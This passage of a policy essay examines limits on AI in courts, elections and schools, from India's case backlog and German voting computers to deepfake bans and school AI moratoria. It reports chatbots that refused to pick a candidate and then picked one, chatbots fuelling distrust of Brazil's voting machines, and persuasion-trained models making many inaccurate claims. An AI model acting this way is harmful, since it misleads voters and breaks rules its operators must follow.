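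Law in Europe already reflects some of these reasons. EU data protection law gives people a qualified right to avoid wholly automated decisions that have legal effects on them. Italian law may go further. Gianluca Grasso, a judge on the country's highest ordinary court, told the Blavatnik School that a decision made entirely by AI would currently be incompatible with the constitution.

### What reserving the decision can cost

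Human judges can be very inconsistent. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), a study of American asylum decisions, found that Colombian applicants in Miami had a 5% chance of winning before one immigration judge and an 88% chance before another in the same building. For these applicants, the right to a human judge meant that the outcome depended partly on chance. AI could expose such differences without making the decisions, for example by warning a court when two judges' rulings diverge.

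The legal scholar Aziz Huq argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that people may be better served by a right to a well-calibrated machine decision than by a right to a human one. His reasons are that human judgement is also flawed and that a human reviewer can make a good machine's results worse. The value of such a right would depend largely on who calibrates the machine and whether a litigant can challenge the calibration.

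Reserving decisions for human judges also makes people wait longer and pay more. Each case needs a judge, who has limited hours, and lawyers charge for the time a long case takes. Someone with a small claim may give up. Human judging will also tend to become more expensive relative to work that AI makes cheaper.

Extra filings may also lengthen the queue. Wilkins mentions three Florida judges who warned in September that AI was producing a flood of hard-to-navigate filings. If one side's AI writes a 200-page brief in a minute, a human judge must either spend hours reading it or let another AI system summarise it.

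### India's backlog

India is the hardest test for reserving decisions for human judges, because so many people there are already waiting for one. The government told Parliament in December 2025 that the courts had 54.9 million pending cases. About 48.5 million were in district and other lower courts, 6.4 million in the high courts and 91,000 in the Supreme Court. The *India Justice Report 2025*, by a group of civil society organisations, counted 21,285 judges, or about 15 for every million people. That makes roughly 2,600 pending cases per judge.

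How far AI could help without deciding anything depends on how much of a judge's time must remain human. Let h be that share and let g be how many times faster AI makes the rest of the work. The number of cases a judge can finish is then multiplied by

1 / [h + (1 − h)/g]

If humans must do half the work and AI makes the other half four times faster, a judge finishes 1.6 times as many cases. Even if AI did the other half instantly, the judge could finish only twice as many.

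Suppose, in round numbers, that India's courts receive and finish 20 million cases a year. With 1.6 times the capacity, they would finish 32 million a year and clear the backlog in about four and a half years. If easier filing also raised new cases by 30%, clearing the backlog would take about nine years, and with a 60% rise the backlog would never shrink.

So India could reserve decisions for human judges and still reduce its delays, provided that filings do not grow as fast as the courts speed up. Using AI for transcription, translation and scheduling alone could save a lot of time. An AI judge would not fix every cause of delay, because many cases stall when a lawyer or witness fails to appear. India could also appoint more judges. In 1987 its Law Commission recommended 50 per million people, more than three times today's number.

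The calculation is less reassuring for people with small disputes, who may wait years for a ruling that takes a judge ten minutes. India's draft would ban even the voluntary AI judge for small claims described earlier, and no district could try one because nobody may relax the ban. An exception allowing AI judges for minor money claims would still let anyone who wants a human judge have one.

Bail is more difficult, because a mistake can take away someone's freedom. At the end of 2022, according to India's National Crime Records Bureau, 434,302 of the country's 573,220 prisoners were still awaiting the end of their trials. Better bail decisions could free many of them. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained software on past arrests in New York City to rank defendants by risk. In their simulation, using these rankings reduced the number of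 people jailed before trial by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

That was a simulation, and risk scores have achieved less in practice. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider them. Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that the share of defendants released rose only slightly, and that the increase faded as judges returned to their old habits. Scores trained on Indian police records could also reproduce the way police treat poor people and lower castes.

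India therefore has good reason to keep risk scores out of bail hearings for now, but not to make the ban impossible to relax. Researchers could run risk-scoring software on old bail cases, without showing any judge the results, and compare its recommendations with what the courts did. If following the recommendations would have safely released many more people, and been no less fair to different castes and religions than judges are, the people in jail would have a strong argument for changing the rule.

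## Elections: rules on voting machines, fake media and AI persuasion

The winner of a flawed election may govern for years, whereas a judge who wrongly refuses bail can release the prisoner at the next hearing. AI can affect an election when people cast and count votes, when campaigns and their supporters publish material, and when voters talk to a chatbot about how to vote.

Protections work differently for voting machines, fake media and AI persuasion. Election authorities buy the voting equipment, so they can refuse a machine. Anyone with a phone can make a fake video, so a rule on campaign media applies to millions of people, and lawmakers usually limit it to a period before the vote. Most chatbot conversations run through a few companies, which lawmakers can regulate without regulating voters.

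### The German voting computers

The clearest case of a court limiting a technology because the public could not check it comes from Germany and predates today's AI. In the 2005 general election, about two million people in five states voted on computers made by the Dutch company Nedap. Voters pressed keys on a panel, and a small display showed their choice. The machine stored each vote on a removable memory module and added up the totals after the polls closed. It kept no paper record of individual votes.

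A federal institute had tested sample machines and the interior ministry had approved them. When members of the public asked for the test reports, the ministry refused, citing Nedap's company secrets. According to EDRi's *No e-voting in Germany*, the political scientist Joachim Wiesner and his son Ulrich, a physicist, brought the challenge. Parliament rejected their complaints in December 2006, and they went to court.

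The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* (2009) rests on the principle that elections must be public, which the judges derived from Germany's constitutional commitments to democracy, the republic and the rule of law. Every citizen must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting reliably and without specialist knowledge. Fraud with paper ballots takes a lot of effort and carries a high risk of discovery, whereas a single change to a program can alter the votes on every machine that runs it without observers at the polling station noticing.

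The judges considered several possible justifications for the machines and rejected each of them:

- Official testing could not replace checks by citizens, because it happens long before the vote and only specialists can assess it. Publishing the source code would not help much either, for the same reason.
- The machines prevented some spoiled ballots and counting errors, but so would a machine that also kept a separate record for people to check.
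- Secrecy was no obstacle, since voters can check a record of their own vote without showing it to anyone.
- The constitution does not require a result on election night, and hand counts usually produced a provisional one within hours anyway.

The principle allows exceptions. For example, nobody can watch a postal voter fill in the ballot, but the judges accepted postal voting because it lets more people take part.

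Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the use of voting computers in the 2005 Bundestag election was unconstitutional, as was the ordinance that allowed it, but it let the result stand. *Use of voting computers in 2005 Bundestag election unconstitutional* (2009) explains that there was no sign of malfunction or manipulation, so the interest in keeping an elected parliament outweighed the error. Parliament remained free to permit other machines, such as ones that print each vote on paper for the voter to check and officials to keep, but Germans have voted on paper ever since.

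### What the German test would mean for AI

The judges required a way to check the result without trusting the machine, but they did not require citizens to understand how the machine works. An AI system that reads ballots could therefore meet the requirement, even if its workings are obscure, as long as people can count the same ballots by hand.

Checking can also be cheap. Suppose a machine reports that a candidate won by 2% of the ballots when the opponent in fact won or tied. Misreading one ballot changes the gap by at most two votes, so the machine must have misread at least 1% of them. The chance that a random sample of n ballots contains no misread ballot is then at most

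0.99ⁿ

which falls below 5% at n = 299. Officials who compare about 300 paper ballots with the machine's reading of each will therefore have at least a 95% chance of finding an error, however many people voted. If the reported margin is 0.2%, they need about 3,000. Citizens can watch the comparison, though they have to trust the statistics. A full hand count removes the need for that too.

Some democracies run elections that don't meet the German standard. In Estonia's 2023 parliamentary election, more than half the voters voted online, relying on cryptographic checks that few of them could follow. Brazil's voting machines print the totals for each polling station but keep no paper copy of each vote, and the German judges considered that kind of summary insufficient.

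Brazil's experience also supports the German judges' argument that public checks allow officials to refute unjustified suspicion as well as catch fraud. After the 2022 election, supporters of the losing president, Jair Bolsonaro, claimed without evidence that the machines had cheated him, and officials had no individual paper ballots to recount. But paper ballots do not guarantee trust, since many of Donald Trump's supporters still believed that he had won Georgia in 2020 after the state recounted about five million presidential ballots by hand.

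### The Dutch return to paper

The Netherlands gave up Nedap's machines for more practical reasons. Nearly all Dutch voters were using voting computers by 2006, when a campaign group called We Don't Trust Voting Computers obtained some. Its members showed on television that someone with a few minutes' access could replace the program chips and change the count. They also picked up radio signals from the display at a distance, which could reveal how a person had voted. The government withdrew its approval in 2007 and returned the whole country to paper ballots the next year. It also ended internet voting, which 19,815 people had used in the 2006 parliamentary election.

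The Dutch campaigners exposed faults that a better machine might not have, so their case for shielding elections weakens as the technology improves. The German judges had no evidence of a fault in the 2005 election. Even a perfectly secure machine would fail their test if it left citizens nothing to check, so better technology does not weaken their case.

Both countries easily returned to paper voting because officials still knew how to run it. Ireland made the mistake of buying enough electronic voting machines for the whole country after a 2002 trial in only three of its 42 constituencies. Public opposition stopped the plan in 2004, and the government eventually scrapped the machines.

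### South Korea's ninety-day ban

South Korean politicians campaigned with AI before they restricted it. In the 2022 presidential campaign, an AI avatar of the candidate Yoon Suk Yeol gave cheeky answers to questions and became popular with voters in their twenties and thirties. A few months later, some local candidates used an avatar of him to fake his endorsement.

Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026) reports that lawmakers first leaned towards allowing labelled AI material, but moved to a blanket ban after one of them argued that fake videos are hard to define in law and easy to abuse. The ban's 90-day period matched an existing rule that stops members of parliament from publishing reports on their own work before an election. It was not based on any estimate of how long a deepfake (a realistic AI imitation of a person) keeps misleading voters.

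| | When it applies | What it forbids | Does a label make it lawful? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | From 90 days before the vote | Realistic AI-made sound, images or video used for campaigning | No | Up to seven years in prison, or a fine of 10–50 million won |
| Brazil | From 72 hours before the vote to 24 hours after | New AI content using the image or voice of a candidate or public figure | No | Removal, with further proceedings possible |
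| California (struck down) | From 120 days before the vote | Deceptive AI content likely to harm a candidate | Yes, for parody | Damages and court orders |
| EU AI Act | Always | Failing to disclose a deepfake, outside personal use | Yes | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

Verfassungsblog's *Every Fake You Make* (2024) notes that earlier Asian laws on false news generally required prosecutors to show that a falsehood was likely to do harm. South Korea's ban and a similar law in Singapore drop that requirement. This lets prosecutors act faster, but it also lets them prosecute someone whose video misled nobody.

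Officials have mostly used the ban to have posts deleted. By 20 May 2026, two weeks before local elections, the election commission had requested 8,832 deletions, issued 32 warnings and filed two criminal complaints. Eight days later, deletion requests had passed 10,300, close to the 10,510 recorded for the whole 2025 presidential election, according to Asia Business Daily's *Surge in Election Campaign 'Deepfake Posts' Violations*. Nobody knows how many posts the commission missed, and officials admit they struggle to find material in private group chats.

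The best-known conviction did not require the ban because the claim involved was plainly false. In February, before the 90-day period began, a man hoping to become a district mayor in Ulsan posted a fake news report claiming that *TIME* magazine had chosen him to lead the district. In December, a court fined him 2 million won under a separate provision that punishes false statements more heavily when they use deepfakes, as 이 (2026) reported in *타임 표지에 예비후보 얼굴 합성했다가”…딥페이크 선거운동 첫 고발, 유죄 판결*.

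The deepfake ban also covers cases where nobody lied. Open Net Korea's *Open Net Files a Constitutional Complaint Challenging the Deepfake Prohibition Provisions* (2025) objects that it covers true statements, labelled videos, parodies and videos the person shown has agreed to. In 2025 the election commission complained to the authorities about material that included pictures of presidential candidates in prison uniforms, according to Asia Business Daily's *Election Commission Files First Complaint Over Deepfake Electioneering*. Such a picture might fool someone, but if a newspaper cartoonist drew the same scene, most readers would take it as an opinion.

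Lawmakers could more easily justify a ban limited to realistic fakes that show a candidate saying or doing something they didn't. Officials would then have to decide what is false, which takes time and invites accusations of bias. A blanket ban avoids that decision but also restricts people who have misled no one.

### Brazil's seventy-two hours

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) writes the country's detailed election rules and judges disputes under them. Its *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) covers the October 2026 general election. From 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, the resolution forbids anyone to publish new AI content that uses the image or voice of a candidate or public figure. At other times, campaigns must label AI material and name the technology they used. A 2024 rule also forbids deepfakes made to help or harm a candidate.

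The short period fits the danger that a fake will appear too late to be corrected. A candidate who learns of a fake three weeks before the vote can deny it, and journalists can trace it, but a candidate who learns of it the night before cannot reach everyone who saw it. In Slovakia in 2023, a recording that seemed to show a party leader discussing how to rig the election appeared two days before the vote, when the law restricted campaigning. His party lost, though nobody has shown that the recording was the reason.

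The resolution also lets a judge require the publisher of a video to show how they used AI and that the information is true, if proving the video is fake would be too burdensome for the person complaining. This helps a candidate with little money for experts, but it could burden an ordinary voter who made a joke video and kept no record of how they made it.

Senado Notícias' *TSE destaca normalidade no 1º turno e redução das denúncias de desinformação* (2026) quotes the president of Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) as saying the first round, on 4 October, had gone normally. Reports to the court's alert system about attacks on the electoral process or attempts to stop people voting had fallen sharply. The drop may mean there was less disinformation, or only that fewer people reported it.

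However, Melo (2026), in *Plataformas mantêm anúncios e recomendações políticas irregulares no dia da votação*, found that platforms were still carrying irregular political advertisements on voting day. Some were fraudulent, imitating the TSE and telling people they could vote online. By late October the court was handling a record 804 cases, and deepfakes and campaigns' use of WhatsApp were among its main difficulties (Meio News, *TSE bate recorde com 804 ações na reta final do 2º turno*, 2026). The resolution exempts messages that individuals send consensually in private or in restricted groups, so a fake can spread widely there without breaking the propaganda rules.

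None of this shows whether the 72-hour ban worked. To find out, researchers would have to compare how fakes spread before and during the ban, and account for campaigns having the most reason to publish them in the last days of the campaign.

### Why an American judge struck down California's law

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, posted a mock advertisement in which an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk shared it. That September California passed two laws against election deepfakes. AB 2839 let people sue anyone who knowingly or recklessly distributed deceptive AI content about a candidate in the 120 days before an election. It also required parody to carry a label at least as large as the largest other text on the screen. AB 2655 required large platforms to block or label deceptive AI content about elections.

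Kohls sued over AB 2839, whose required label would have filled the screen in his video. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, the federal judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025. American law protects political speech even when it is false, with narrow exceptions such as defamation and fraud. A state that restricts speech because of its content must show that nothing less restrictive would work. Mendez held that California had not shown this, because existing law covered the worst cases and candidates could answer a fake with speech of their own.

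Mendez struck down AB 2655 instead because it conflicted with Section 230, a federal statute that protects platforms from liability for most of what their users post. A state cannot override that statute, so he did not need to decide whether the rule for platforms violated free speech.

His argument for answering speech with speech is persuasive for a video that appears in July, but much less so for one on the eve of the vote. A law limited to the last three days, and to fakes that a reasonable viewer would believe, would have had a better chance, but it would have left most of the campaign unprotected.

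Two videos from the 2026 midterm campaign show how much depends on a rule's wording. In October 2025 the Republican Senate campaign committee published an AI video of the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer saying a sentence he had really said to a reporter, but not on camera. The next month Mike Collins, a Republican Senate candidate in Georgia, released a video in which an AI version of his opponent, Jon Ossoff, said things Ossoff had never said. A law against false statements might cover Collins's video but not the committee's. A ban like South Korea's would cover both if they appeared within 90 days of the election. A labeling requirement would allow both, but viewers would at least know that the footage was made with AI.

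### How well chatbots persuade voters

Unlike a fake video, which deceives people about what happened, chatbots can change people's votes even when people know they are talking to a chatbot. Two large studies published in December 2025 measured how well they do this.

In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, published in *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues asked people to discuss an election with an AI model instructed to support one of the two leading candidates, chosen at random. They measured preferences on a 100-point scale before and after the discussion. The experiments involved 2,306 Americans before the 2024 election, 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles. A model arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, roughly four times the measured effect of video advertisements in earlier elections. A model arguing for Trump moved likely Harris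 voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the model's candidate moved about 10 points.

The models mostly argued politely and offered facts. When Lin and colleagues told them not to use facts, they became much less persuasive. Some of their factual claims were wrong, and in all three countries the models supporting the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims.

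The other study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Science*, examined what makes a model persuasive. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 people in Britain discuss 707 political issues with 19 models, then checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Tailoring the argument to the individual had little effect. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and the choice of instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. The most effective instruction was to give the person a lot of information.

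Instructing GPT-4o to give information made it less accurate, with 62% of its claims accurate compared with 78% under other instructions. Models trained and instructed for maximum persuasion shifted people's views by about 16 points on average, but nearly a third of their claims were inaccurate. One plausible explanation is that a model made to produce more facts runs out of true ones. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect on their views remained.

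These are large effects, but the researchers paid participants to have the conversation. Few undecided voters will choose to spend ten minutes arguing with a campaign's chatbot. The change in a candidate's lead is roughly

2 × (share of voters who have the conversation) × (share of those who switch and stay switched)

with the 2 because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. If 5% of voters talk to a campaign's chatbot and 2% of those switch for good, the lead changes by 0.2 points. If 40% of voters use a popular assistant that leans the same way, it changes by 1.6 points, enough to decide many close elections. The 2% is only an illustration, since both studies measured attitudes and not votes.

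Rival campaigns' chatbots would also partly cancel each other out, whereas nothing equivalent would offset a general assistant that favoured one side. This is a reason to concentrate rules on the assistants that people already use. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that extra training could make a small, freely available model about as persuasive as GPT-4o, so rules for the big companies would not stop a campaign from training its own persuasive chatbot.

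### What chatbots may tell voters

Companies set most of the existing limits themselves and can drop them without asking voters. In 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering most questions about elections. OpenAI had ChatGPT direct Americans to an official information site when they asked how to vote, and estimates that it refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the main candidates in the month before the election. Its October 2025 policies forbid using its models for political campaigning. Anthropic trains its Claude models to describe opposing views fairly and not to volunteer political opinions.

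Brazil has made such limits law. The TSE's resolution forbids AI providers to favour a candidate directly or indirectly, or to rank, recommend or prioritise candidates, even when a user asks them to. Richter (2026) reports in *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections* that the aim was to keep algorithms from interfering with voters' free choice.

Compliance was poor at first. The Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro tested seven chatbots against the ban in its *Boca de IA* project. In August it reported that the chatbots ranked politicians in 90% of cases, according to Terra's *Quem é o melhor candidato?* (2026). In late September, The Brazilian Report's *Chatbots refuse to pick a candidate for Brazilian voters* (2026) described chatbots that declined to choose a candidate and then chose one anyway.

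By the eve of the vote, researchers at the Getulio Vargas Foundation, a Brazilian university and think tank, had found that chatbots avoided recommending a candidate. But when an answer named both main candidates, it listed Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva before Flávio Bolsonaro 98.7% of the time, according to *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro* (Caparroz, 2026). Caparroz notes that this order is not a sign of political preference. Lula was the sitting president and led the polls, so news reports presumably often named him first too. Any list has to start with someone, but a company that wanted to obey a ban on "prioritising" could put the names in random order.

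The chatbots also cast doubt on Brazil's voting machines, although they got most other facts about the election right. Mori (2026) reports in *Plataformas de IA generativa têm reforçado desconfiança no sistema eleitoral* that the research centre InternetLab found them reinforcing distrust of the electoral system. A ban on recommending candidates does not address this problem. It also does not prevent the kind of persuasion that Lin and colleagues measured, because a chatbot can favour a candidate through its choice of facts without recommending a vote.

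Rules for chatbots are easier to check than rules for fake videos, because outsiders can ask each chatbot the same question a thousand times and publish the answers, as the Brazilian researchers did, without reading anyone's private messages. But a chatbot that remembers a user's earlier conversations may answer that user differently, which makes these tests less reliable.

A strict ban can also deprive voters of useful help. In a 2025 study led by the UK AI Security Institute, Lennart Luettgau and colleagues estimated that 13% of eligible British voters had used a chatbot to inform their choice in the 2024 election. In their experiments with 2,858 people, researching political issues with a chatbot increased knowledge as much as searching the internet did. Someone who asks which candidates would raise the minimum wage needs a list of candidates selected by policy, but a company might refuse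 to give one for fear of breaking a law against ranking or suggesting candidates. Lawmakers could let chatbots compare candidates, with sources, on an issue the voter names, and forbid only advice on whom to choose.

### How much election deepfakes have mattered

Deepfakes mostly did not disrupt the 2024 elections, though many people had expected them to. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 cases of AI use in that year's elections and found that half involved no attempt to deceive. For the other half, they argued that people could have made similarly misleading content without AI at little cost. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections.

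Those figures cover only material that somebody found, mostly on public platforms. They also come from a time when convincing video was harder to make. In the 2024 fake that most alarmed American officials, thousands of people in New Hampshire received phone calls in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. Regulators traced the calls and fined the consultant behind them $6 million. The calls do not seem to have reduced turnout, but they could have done more harm in a close general election.

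Defenders of bans also worry that politicians will dismiss real recordings as fake. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested such claims in experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who falsely called a scandal misinformation gained support when people had read about the scandal, but generally not when they had seen a video of it. If viewers start to doubt all video, false denials may work there too. Banning deepfakes for a few weeks would do little to prevent that doubt, because people see AI videos all year. Giving voters a way to confirm that a recording is real would help more, for the same reason the German judges wanted a vote count that citizens could check.

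## Schools: pauses on student use of AI

Lawmakers and judges have mostly restricted particular uses of AI in courts and elections. The two largest school districts in the United States, New York City and Los Angeles, have gone further and kept generative AI away from most of their pupils for a school year. Both had banned ChatGPT before and reversed the bans within months.

### From the first bans to the moratoria of September 2026

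Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT in December 2022, weeks after its release, and New York blocked it on school devices and networks in January 2023. Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland soon followed. The bans did not last (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). By May 2023 New York's schools chancellor wanted to "embrace" ChatGPT, and in August the Los Angeles superintendent was considering looser rules. Neither ban came with an end date or a study, so officials had no findings of their own when they reconsidered.

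Los Angeles then took the opposite approach and in March 2024 launched Ed, its own AI assistant for pupils and parents. The company behind it, AllHere, collapsed within months, and the district switched the assistant off. Pupils aged 13 and over could still use other AI tools under supervision once they had taken a lesson on "digital citizenship", according to LAist's *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (2026).

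New York published draft citywide rules only in March 2026, sorting uses of AI by the colours of a traffic light. Teachers could use AI for lesson ideas but never to set grades or decide on discipline, as The Star's *In NYC classes, teachers can use AI to plan* (2026) reported. Almost all use by pupils was yellow, which left the decision to each teacher.

Many parents and experts thought this far too loose. In April more than 250 doctors, child development experts and advocacy organisations called for a five-year halt in all grades, according to *Mamdani to New York City kids* (Gioino, 2026). In June a majority of the city council asked for a two-year halt. GovTech's *New York City Council Asks Schools to Pause AI Adoption* (2026) reports that 29 of the 51 members signed the letter, complaining that the city had not sufficiently engaged parents and teachers or addressed pupils' privacy. The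 chancellor, Kamar Samuels, admitted that the draft had "missed the mark" and paused software purchases over the summer. On 2 September, eight days before term began, the city announced its one-year moratorium.

The Los Angeles moratorium became public later the same day, almost by accident. *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026) describes how staff mentioned, at the first meeting of a new school board committee on AI, that pupils could no longer use generative AI. Senior administrators had decided this on their own authority, in the spirit of the board's June vote to limit screen time, and board members had not known. Parents who had come to demand a moratorium rewrote their speeches on the spot to thank the district.

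The board members present broadly agreed with the restriction, though one, Nick Melvoin, was uncomfortable that it had not come from the board. That should also trouble anyone who defends shields on grounds of consent, because a rule that elected members learn about by chance has not been debated, even if it is popular.

### What the two rules cover

| | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
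| Pupils under the moratorium | Nearly 600,000, up to eighth grade | About 378,000, in every grade |
| What it stops | Pupils' use of generative AI in school software | Pupils' use of generative AI on district devices and accounts |
| High schools | Approved pilots, career courses and lessons about AI | No generative AI for pupils |
| Staff | May plan lessons and do routine tasks with AI, but not grade | Teachers may use AI on district devices |
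| Pupils' own devices at home | No detailed guidance | No rule, though district accounts stay blocked |
| Who decided | The mayor and chancellor, after public consultation | Senior administrators, without a board vote |
| Next step | A panel's report in April 2027 | A committee's recommendations by the end of the school year |

Under its new rule, New York City is disabling AI features in 38 software products that schools already own, and it will drop any product whose maker cannot switch them off, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026). One is Amira, a digital reading tutor used in 222 schools. Officials did not publish the full list or explain how they would check that the AI features were off. They exempted the reading and maths tests that track pupils' progress during the year.

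Los Angeles uses a web filter that blocks any site or app the filter's maker has classed as an AI tool. This is simpler, and it covers teenagers, who are more likely than small children to have a chatbot write an essay. But it also blocks AI for a 17-year-old who is learning to program, while New York would let that student use it in a career course.

Pupils in New York's high schools may use the five pilot tools only briefly. Quill, which helps them find evidence in a text, is limited to 15 minutes a week, and Edia, a maths coach, to 20 minutes. New York City Public Schools says that no pupil will take part in more than one pilot. Every high-school pupil must also take two 45-minute lessons a year on how AI works and when to use it.

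Both districts let teachers prepare worksheets with AI tools that their pupils may not use. This is consistent if the aim is to make pupils do their own thinking, but would make little sense if it were to keep AI out of education. Some campaigners in New York want tighter limits on staff use as well.

Neither district has a solution for AI use in homework. Los Angeles officials said in September that they had no policy on pupils' own devices, and Samuels said that New York's schools would need parents' support. Teachers had criticised the March draft for the same gap.

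In November Google announced that schools could use its search engine only if they opted in to AI, and Los Angeles said it was reviewing the decision (Yu, 2026, *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?*). Common Sense Media's *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools* describes a test in which the AI features in Google Search completed all 180 homework assignments, and adds that administrators cannot turn those features off. Los Angeles may therefore have to choose between its moratorium and Google Search. Neither district has yet published findings on how its moratorium has affected pupils' work.

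### Calls for longer pauses, and South Korea's retreat

Other campaigns want pauses longer than a year. The California Federation of Teachers, a union with 120,000 members, asked Governor Gavin Newsom in November for a three-year halt in state schools up to eighth grade, according to the Taiwanese site Yam News (2026). Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) reported that school board candidates in Chicago have been signing a pledge to seek three years without generative AI.

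*Why California teachers want a statewide pause on AI in classrooms* (2026), a CalMatters guest commentary of 2 December, says teachers want a moratorium until they have had training and California has adopted stronger privacy protections. The state could meet both conditions, and everyone could see whether it had, unlike with New York's promise to study the effects. But the state could meet them without finding out whether AI helps anyone learn, so teachers might be trained to use tools that don't work.

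In March 2025 South Korea introduced AI textbooks for mathematics, English and computing, which adjusted exercises to each pupil's level. The government had planned to make them compulsory, but after parents and teachers objected it let schools choose. Users complained of errors, technical faults and extra work. In August 2025 the National Assembly stripped the books of their status as official textbooks and made them optional teaching material. The news site Rest of World reported in October that the government had spent more than 1.2 trillion won (about $850 million) on the books, and that the number of schools using them had fallen from 4,095 in the first term to 2,095 in the second.

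A few months of use exposed practical problems with the textbooks that a year of committee meetings might have missed. But the rollout was very expensive and included no randomised comparison that could show whether the books improved learning. The decision to demote them was political, since the president who took office in June 2025 had campaigned on it. The textbooks also relied mostly on adaptive exercises, so their failure is weak evidence about today's AI tutors.

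### What experiments show about AI and learning

At the September announcement, Mayor Zohran Mamdani said he had seen no study showing that AI benefits elementary and middle school pupils, except research sponsored by companies that stood to profit. Most of the good experiments involve older pupils, and the results depend heavily on how the AI responds when a pupil asks for the answer.

The best-known trial, reported by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), took place at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, nearly a thousand pupils in grades 9 to 11 practised problems and then sat an exam without help. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise with only their books and notes, with a plain chatbot, or with a guarded tutor. The chatbot and the tutor both ran on GPT-4, OpenAI's best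 model at the time. Teachers supplied the tutor with the correct solution to each problem and pupils' common mistakes, and the researchers instructed it to give hints without revealing the answer.

During practice, pupils with the plain chatbot did 48% better than pupils who used only books, and those with the tutor did 127% better. In the exam, the plain chatbot group scored 17% lower than the book group, and the tutor group scored about the same as the book group. Many pupils had asked the plain chatbot for solutions, and they did not realise that they had learned less.

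The California union cites the 17% figure as a reason for its three-year halt. The trial supports keeping plain chatbots out of maths practice, but it is weaker evidence for banning every AI tool. It also doesn't show that pupils would lose much under such a ban, because the guarded tutor's large advantage during practice disappeared in the exam.

A trial in Nigeria was more encouraging. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025), by Martín De Simone and colleagues at the World Bank, describes a six-week after-school English programme for first-year senior secondary pupils in Benin City in mid-2024. Pupils worked in pairs with Microsoft's Copilot, which also used GPT-4, while teachers set the tasks and guided them. Pupils who won a place by lottery scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than those who did not, a gain that would lift a pupil from the middle of the class to about the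 59th percentile. Girls and pupils who started with better marks gained the most.

The World Bank equates the overall gain to between one and a half and two years of ordinary schooling, but that figure depends as much on how little pupils there normally learn in a year as on Copilot. The comparison group had no extra lessons, so the trial cannot separate the effect of AI from the effect of about 18 more hours of English with a teacher in the room.

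Later trials used better comparisons. In late 2025 Google and the British maths platform Eedi tested LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini adapted for teaching, with 165 pupils in five British secondary schools. Human tutors checked every message before it went out and approved about three-quarters of them with little or no change. Pupils who had LearnLM's help solved 66.2% of the first problems they met on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for pupils who had only human tutors. The sample was small, and this is the kind of company research that Mamdani discounts.

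In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Angel Chung, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues followed about 770 pupils at ten high schools in Taipei through a five-month programming course. All the pupils had the same chatbot tutor. For half of them, software also chose each new problem based on their progress, while the rest worked through a fixed sequence. The first group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a final exam taken without AI. The gain came from giving pupils problems of the right difficulty. Because every pupil had the chatbot, the study did not test whether they would have done better or worse without AI.

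In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic asked 52 adult programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant based on GPT-4o. In a quiz afterwards, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. Among those who used it, people who had asked it to explain ideas did much better than people who had it do the work.

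All these models are now well behind the best available. In the Turkish trial, the plain version of GPT-4 gave the right answer only about half the time, while current models rarely get school mathematics wrong. Accurate explanations could help pupils who want them, but copying could also become more tempting, since a copied answer would nearly always earn full marks. The old trials therefore do not measure how well today's tutors teach. Their finding about copying is likely to last longer, because it concerns what pupils do when an easy answer is available.

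Evidence about younger children is much thinner. A trial of Rori, a maths tutor that works by text message, covered about a thousand pupils in grades 3 to 9 at 11 schools in Ghana and found a gain of 0.37 standard deviations after eight months. People connected with the school network that developed Rori helped to write the study, so it too falls under Mamdani's exception. There is also no good evidence of harm at that age. The California union warns that AI may weaken pupils' neural connections, citing research from MIT. The best-known MIT study on the subject recorded the brain activity of 54 adults while they wrote essays. It found less connectivity in those using ChatGPT, but less activity during an easier task is not brain damage.

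### Time to build skills, against lost tutoring

The case for keeping chatbots from young children rests more on how they learn than on these trials. A nine-year-old who cannot yet do long division cannot tell whether a chatbot has done it properly. Early practice with chatbots would also do little to prepare that child for work, because the products will have changed completely by then. These reasons support an age limit rather than a one-year moratorium, since next year's nine-year-olds will be in the same position. A one-year moratorium makes sense only if the city expects to learn something or get something ready in that time.

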